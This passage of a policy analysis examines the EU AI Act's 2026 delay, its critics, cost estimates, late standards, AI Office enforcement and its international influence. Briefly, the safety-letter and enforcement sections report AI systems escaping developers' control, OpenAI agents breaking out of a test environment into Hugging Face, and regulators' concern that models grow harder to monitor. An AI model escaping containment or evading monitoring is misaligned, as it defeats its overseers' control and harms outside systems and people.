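The same letter called the AI Omnibus "procedurally deeply flawed" and asked legislators to reject it. The Commission had published no separate impact assessment, which would normally compare several options and their effects. According to Niestadt, the Commission's own guidance requires one when a proposal is likely to have major effects or when there are real alternatives. The Commission replied that its amendments were "technical in nature". It had published a working document estimating costs and savings, and had held several consultations, though these were short; the call for evidence ran for four weeks.

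The new start dates may be "technical" changes, but the term hardly fits the plan to end companies' AI literacy duty, which was expected to produce more than half of the package's savings. The critics are right about the procedure, although Parliament and the Council later fixed some of what they objected to.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, say the procedure favoured industry. By their count, reported by Soares, 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. At one consultation event, organisers polled attendees on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Unequal access does not prove that companies wrote the proposal, but an impact assessment would have given outsiders something to check it against.

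The groups objected in July 2025, four months before the proposal, in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). In April 2026 some thirty organisations wrote separately about products under Annex I, as Agence Europe reported, and in May several groups asked legislators to vote down the final deal. Rejection would have restored the August start date while the standards and some national authorities were still missing. EDRi answers that the Commission should have spent its effort on guidance, standards and enforcement. That is a fair criticism of the preceding two years, but by May 2026 it was too late for that work to help a company facing an August deadline.

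BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the package's delay, weaker literacy duty, end of registration, lighter treatment for more medium-sized companies, and wider permission to use sensitive data. Its director, Agustín Reyna, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", according to Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the machinery exemption, which German manufacturers wanted most. Bracy reports that after the May deal, BEUC welcomed the return of registration and the shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content. But Reyna said future Commission rules for individual sectors could still undermine safeguards.

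Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Armangau he expects harm such as a biased model denying someone a loan, or an insurer charging someone more because a model predicts poor health, without the person knowing. Privacy and equality law already restrict some of these decisions, so borrowers have some protection during the delay. But they will wait longer for the rules that would require a lender's supplier to check a model for bias before selling it.

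The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, were less hostile. In a joint opinion, they supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement. They opposed the changes to registration and literacy, as Niestadt notes, and wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive data to find bias. Such data can reveal discrimination, but companies that collect them can also leak or misuse them. Legislators agreed to allow this use only when strictly necessary. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the authorities also wanted a formal role in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision.

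Another objection in the April letter, which got less attention, concerns access to documents. The original Act lets equality bodies and similar institutions demand documents about high-risk systems directly from the companies and public bodies concerned. According to the letter, the negotiating positions of all three EU institutions restricted this power. An equality body investigating a police force would then depend more on another authority for evidence.

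### Product-safety law and fundamental rights

Some legal scholars think the Act's design is flawed in ways that changing its dates cannot fix. In *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue that the law leaves critical decisions to the providers of AI systems, without adequate oversight or means of redress.

Product-safety law suits hazards that engineers can measure. A laboratory can test how hot a kettle's handle gets, and a standard can set a limit. There is no similar test for whether a hiring tool treats people fairly. A tool may make equally accurate predictions for two ethnic groups and still reject qualified people from one of them more often. Deciding which kind of equality matters is a legal and political judgement. Under the Act, the tool's maker will usually decide, with help from a standard that technical committees wrote. Safety law also accepts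 some remaining risk if a product is useful enough, but a court would not excuse discrimination because it was rare.

The Act gives people who suffer such harm a right to complain to an authority and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation, but no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

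Supporters of the Act can reply to Smuha and Yeung that it adds to equality and privacy law, under which courts still decide what counts as discrimination. The logs and documents it requires could help a claimant prove a case. That is a good reason to keep the Act, but supporters who give it are conceding that the Act mainly provides evidence and that other laws have to protect those rights.

### What trade unions want

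Trade unions see a similar gap in the workplace. The Act requires employers to inform workers about a high-risk system but does not require them to negotiate. A warehouse operator could meet this duty by announcing that software will set shifts and rate performance, even if every worker objected.

The European Trade Union Confederation, which represents national unions at EU level, has asked since 2022 for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. It wants unions to have access to outside experts and to bargain over these systems before employers introduce them, and it wants a person to stay in control of decisions about workers. The AI Act permits such a directive because it allows the EU and national governments to adopt rules more favourable to workers.

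The EU already has a partial model in its 2024 directive on platform work, which governments had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. A delivery app covered by the directive may not let software alone dismiss a courier, and it must consult workers' representatives about automated management. Unions want comparable rights for all employees. A new law would add to the overlap in EU digital rules that some employers already complain about, but the AI Act can't easily provide these rights. It mostly regulates how companies build AI systems, while the unions object to employers' power to impose them.

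The weaker literacy duty could also undermine human oversight, one of the Act's main protections for workers, because a manager who does not understand a ranking tool is in a poor position to overrule it. Michele Molè of the University of Groningen criticised both the weaker duty and the wider use of sensitive data, according to Niestadt.

### What safety organisations want

Organisations that worry about catastrophic accidents and misuse care most about the rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Unlike AI companies' voluntary promises, these rules can be enforced with fines and removal from the market, and they bind American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU.

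In November 2026 three such organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, made up mainly of the EU's heads of state and government. Other signatories included two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, written for the Future of Life Institute, itself a safety organisation. The signatories say that systemic risk changed sharply during 2026, as new models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems outside their developers' control attacked European computer systems.

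The first demand in their letter is full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They want the Commission, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents, to follow up with its own evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The letter also calls for the EU to be able to check developers' computing figures and safety test results independently, because the most demanding duties rest largely on what developers declare about themselves. A developer that understated how much computing power it had used could stay below the compute threshold and escape the extra duties altogether, and an authority that relied on the developer's own figures would not notice.

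The Code already asks signatories to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the Act already lets the Commission examine a model. Verification therefore depends more on people and equipment than on a new law. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The letter's remaining request is for the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed. This goes beyond what the Act could provide. The signatories argue that all these measures would benefit European companies too.

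### The copyright dispute

Authors, musicians and publishers complain that developers trained models on their work without permission or payment. Since 2019, EU copyright law has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. Many developers rely on this exception to train their models.

The Act builds on this law by requiring providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The policy must cover how the provider detects and respects owners' reservations. The Code of Practice translates this requirement into specific commitments, such as obeying the standard file that websites use to exclude automated crawlers. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

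A large coalition of rightsholders' organisations called the package a "missed opportunity" within days. The reason is that the template lets a large developer list only the top 10% of the domains it took web content from, ranked by how much it took from each. A novelist may learn that a developer copied a big site but not whether it copied her book, and a small publisher's site may not appear at all. Without knowing whether their work was used, rightsholders struggle to negotiate licences or bring claims.

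Developers answer that a complete list would reveal trade secrets, since the choice of training data is part of what makes one model better than another. According to the Act's recitals, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, which partly supports the developers' position. Developers also object that, under the recitals, a company that sells a model in the EU should follow the copyright rules even if it trained the model elsewhere. The technology association CCIA told Armangau that this conflicts with international principles. Rightsholders see it as essential, because otherwise a developer could avoid EU rules by training abroad.

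The rightsholders have the stronger argument on disclosure. The Act says the summary should help owners exercise their rights, and a list of the biggest websites does little to help most of them. A confidential search service could let owners check whether a work was in the data without making the whole list public.

Courts, not the Act, decide whether training or using a model infringes copyright. Pliauškaitė reports that in November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that a chatbot may infringe press publishers' rights when it uses their online articles to answer questions in real time. His opinion does not bind the court, and it concerns a chatbot's answers, so a ruling along the same lines could leave the dispute over training data open.

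### What the polls show

Supporters of regulation often say that the public agrees with them. In the Commission's Eurobarometer survey *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, published in February 2025, 84% of respondents agreed that robots and AI require careful management. The survey drew on interviews with about 26,400 people in all 27 member states in spring 2024. Few people would oppose careful management, so the wording made a high figure likely. The question did not mention the AI Act or what compliance might cost.

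The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew interviewed more than 28,000 adults outside the United States, plus a separate American sample. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Only nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU. People may also trust the EU on AI without having heard of the Act, and they could trust its decision to delay the high-risk rules.

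## The factual disputes: costs, standards, enforcement and influence abroad

### What compliance costs

Published figures on the AI Act differ most on cost. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a company would spend at most €10,000 on compliance and paperwork for a high-risk system. Three months later, Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted almost 20% less investment in AI. Benjamin Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the Washington think tank ITIF. According to Tech Monitor, the Commission called the estimate "flawed" and the Center stood by it.

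Mueller took his main number from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led for the Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), the researchers objected to how he used it. Their study found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system if its maker met none of the requirements already. Mueller seems to have applied that 17% to all AI spending in Europe, but the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of the total and the Commission put at 5–15%. With a 10% share, Mueller's method gives about €3 billion. The true figure would be lower still, because many companies already test their systems for accuracy and keep some documentation.

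CEPS was defending its own work, but it is right on this point. Mueller also counted whole sectors, such as education, as high-risk, when the draft covered only particular uses within them, such as grading students or deciding admissions.

The dispute about small firms is harder to resolve. It depends on the quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and corrects its products. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Here is the first-year bill for a small maker of a CV-screening tool, using the Commission's maximum for the other work:

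| First-year cost | Firm with a quality system | Firm that needs a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Other compliance work | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Setting up the quality system | None | €193,000–330,000 |
| Maintaining it | No new cost | €71,400 |
| Total | €10,000 | €274,400–411,400 |

In a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller warned small and mid-sized firms of costs up to €400,000. CEPS suspected that he had added its highest estimate for setting up a quality system to one year's maintenance. Commission staff left the quality system out of their estimate because they thought most AI companies already had one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). That is a fair assumption for a maker of medical scanners, but a start-up that has sold only recruitment software may well have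 to build a system from nothing. Including the quality system is therefore realistic for some firms, though a second product would cost them much less. The Act also lets small providers keep a quality system in proportion to their size.

Later estimates still differ widely. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *AI Act help or hindrance SMEs*, puts a small firm's costs at €301,200, or €229,444 with help from EU-funded innovation hubs and testing centres. Its other method, which calculates costs as a share of the AI market's value, gives about €4 million. The Commission has moved towards its critics' view. Niestadt notes that Commission staff accepted in 2025 that several compliance costs could be higher than they had estimated in 2021.

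The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports an estimate by DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, that complying with the Act costs the whole economy €3.3 billion a year. The association puts the cost of EU cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion a year. Even by the industry's own figures, the AI Act is a small part of the burden that Draghi and others complain about.

Developers of large models can bear the cost of compliance most easily. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that Parliament's draft rules would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the cost of building a general-purpose model. It assumed five full-time staff for three months and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. The organisation campaigns for strict rules and costed an earlier text, but the true cost would have to be many times higher than its estimate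 before compliance became a major expense for these companies.

The savings from the AI Omnibus are also smaller than the Commission's headline figure of up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that figure depended on ending the AI literacy duty, which legislators only softened. Another €68–204 million depended on the later deadlines. If the softer duty saves nothing, at most about €207 million a year remains, and nearly all of those savings end when the high-risk duties start.

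None of these figures isolates the Act's effect on European AI investment or adoption. Mueller's 20% figure was a forecast about a draft of the Act. Comparing Europe with the United States would not isolate the effect either, because their capital markets and other laws also differ. A better test would compare European companies whose products fall just inside Annex III with similar companies just outside it, before and after December 2027.

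Small businesses are less united against the Act than the campaign to stop the clock suggested. The heads of two prominent start-ups, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, signed the letter asking for a two-year pause. SMEunited, which represents small firms in all trades, wanted the start dates to depend on standards and official guidance being available. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the AI Omnibus "a step forward" but said that simplification alone would not reduce dependence on foreign technology, and it wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers. Niestadt reports that small firms in the Commission's consultation asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

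### Whether late standards justified the delay

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI standards by April 2025. The committees missed that deadline, and in October 2025 the two organisations adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. Under these measures, a draft could skip the final vote if national members had already approved it at the consultation stage. The organisations aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

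Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that work on the standards was well advanced but uneven by July 2026. National members had approved the standard on quality management, which was due to be published that summer. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation. The drafts on bias and data quality were furthest behind, with consultations expected only in September. After a standard is published, the Commission must still officially accept it before companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity.

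The maker of a CV-screening tool needs the standards on bias and data quality more than most of the others. DIGITALEUROPE asked for companies to have twelve months to prepare, which meant the standards had to be official by 2 December 2026. A draft that entered consultation in September was very unlikely to meet that date, so companies may ask for a second delay on the same grounds as the first.

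The missing standards were a good reason not to fine a small company in August 2026 for guessing wrongly what "representative" data meant. Niestadt cites Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel, who complains that the process for writing official guidelines is slow and favours established companies. Starting on time would therefore have hurt small firms most.

The lack of standards does not explain why every high-risk duty had to wait. Standards are voluntary, and the Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" when they are late. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software is ranking them, or to keep logs for six months. Legislators could have started these duties in August 2026 and postponed only those that depend on technical detail.

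They could also have started all the duties and postponed the fines, as the EU did with general-purpose models, whose providers had duties from August 2025 but faced no Commission enforcement until a year later. That year would have produced evidence of compliance costs, but it would have left companies unsure whether a customer or a court might hold them to an unclear duty in the meantime. The missing standards therefore justified delaying much of the makers' work, but not delaying every duty by sixteen months.

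### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models look strong on paper. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, and notes that outside evaluators may get access to source code.

The Commission quickly began using the mildest of these powers, the information request. By 26 August 2026 it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

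According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

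The AI Office's obvious weakness is staffing. Henna Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The safety unit therefore has little more than one employee for each company that received a request in August. A team of this size can read documents and investigate a few cases closely, but it would struggle to test every leading model itself, especially as developers release new ones every few weeks.

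Axel Voss, the German conservative who had warned that the Act's deadlines were too short, said its enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology, according to a POLITICO report cited by Uuk. Voss belongs to von der Leyen's party, so this criticism does not come only from the Commission's usual opponents. However, he made it when the enforcement powers were about two months old.

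The law itself may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than staffing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents in testing before a model's release.

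The Commission has a reasonable answer in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. That wording would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But a company could reply that Article 55 applies only once the model is on the market, and then requires the company to look back at how the model was built. If the company is right, the Act's strictest safety duties would not cover a dangerous model that its developer used only internally.

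To settle this, the Commission would have to order a company to change how it tests unreleased models, or fine it, and the EU's Court of Justice would have to rule on the company's challenge. All the steps reported up to late November 2026 were requests for information, which cannot settle it, so it is still unknown whether the Commission will use its stronger powers.

The Commission can also address some risks through the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, under which it has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the DSA is better than the AI Act for dealing with harms from ChatGPT's design and use, such as risks to elections or minors. The DSA does not regulate how developers build or train models, so it can't replace the AI Act's rules on that.

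### Whether other countries are copying the Act

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the world without other countries' agreement. It can work through companies that follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and through governments that copy EU laws.

Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025) said the AI Act could become a policy template for other states. By September 2026, the New York Times was describing it as a cautionary tale, according to Uuk.

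Laws in other countries give some support to the first view. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring and lending. Its maximum fine is only 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government promised a grace period before imposing any fines. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Both countries took up the idea of risk levels, but Korea left out the EU's heavy penalties.

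The idea lost support elsewhere. Canada's bill on high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 with no penalties for companies. In the United States, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, and Colorado postponed its similar 2024 law in August 2025. These setbacks came before the Commission proposed its own delay in the AI Omnibus, so the Omnibus did not cause them, but it does make it harder for Brussels to present the high-risk rules as a model that works.

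The EU's rules for the most capable models have fared better abroad. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed with a similar law in December. Both resemble the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. But California's law grew out of a stricter state bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so the resemblance may come more from shared concerns than from copying.

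The effect through companies should also be stronger for these models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test that it runs for the AI Office covers American users too. A seller of hiring software can more easily document and monitor its product for European customers alone. Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Better evidence would come from checking whether developers run the same tests and report the same incidents inside and outside the EU, and whether they delay a release everywhere when they have not met a European duty.

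The EU is now also seeking influence through international agreements. Uuk reports that it backs a Finnish-Norwegian plan, which 20 more countries have joined, to create an international body that would monitor AI safety. Virkkunen is also pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The United States has resisted international regulation, though the Financial Times reported in November that EU officials hoped the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would make a deal more likely. These efforts suggest that the EU does not expect other countries to adopt its rules on their own.

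### Pressure for another amendment

The AI Omnibus was the first step of the Commission's plan to simplify digital law. The second is a "digital fitness check" of how all the EU's digital laws work together. Its public consultation ran from 19 November 2025 to 11 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Fitness Check*. A fitness check doesn't change any law by itself, but its findings could be used to justify a new proposal.

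Virkkunen has signalled that she wants to go further. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published on 4 November 2026, announces a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation, both general and sector-specific. The phrase does not commit her to any particular change to the AI Act. The special envoy's industrial AI plan calls more directly for simpler rules. The proposal to take medical devices out of the Act's main regime is also still pending.

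The incidents of summer 2026 pushed politicians the other way. In September, von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models, in the words of a Euronews headline (*Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Some MEPs proposed adding rules on liability for damage caused by AI, and the safety organisations demanded full enforcement in their November letter. But according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow.

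These pressures mostly concern different parts of the Act, so they conflict less than they seem to. Manufacturers want relief from the high-risk rules for products, while the incidents involved general-purpose models. The Commission could loosen the product rules and enforce those for general-purpose models more strictly, and Voss's record suggests that some conservatives would support both. Stand-alone systems such as hiring tools are in a weaker position, because no powerful manufacturing lobby is seeking an exemption for them and no recent scandal has made their rules urgent.

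For now the Commission is preparing for the high-risk rules to start on time. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental-rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete from 2 December 2027, and it is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Similar preparations did not prevent the first delay. The amendment that delayed the rules took about eight months from proposal to law, so at the same pace the Commission would have to propose another by spring 2027 to postpone the December deadline. If the bias and data-quality standards are still behind schedule after the winter, the Commission could again cite late standards as the reason for a delay.
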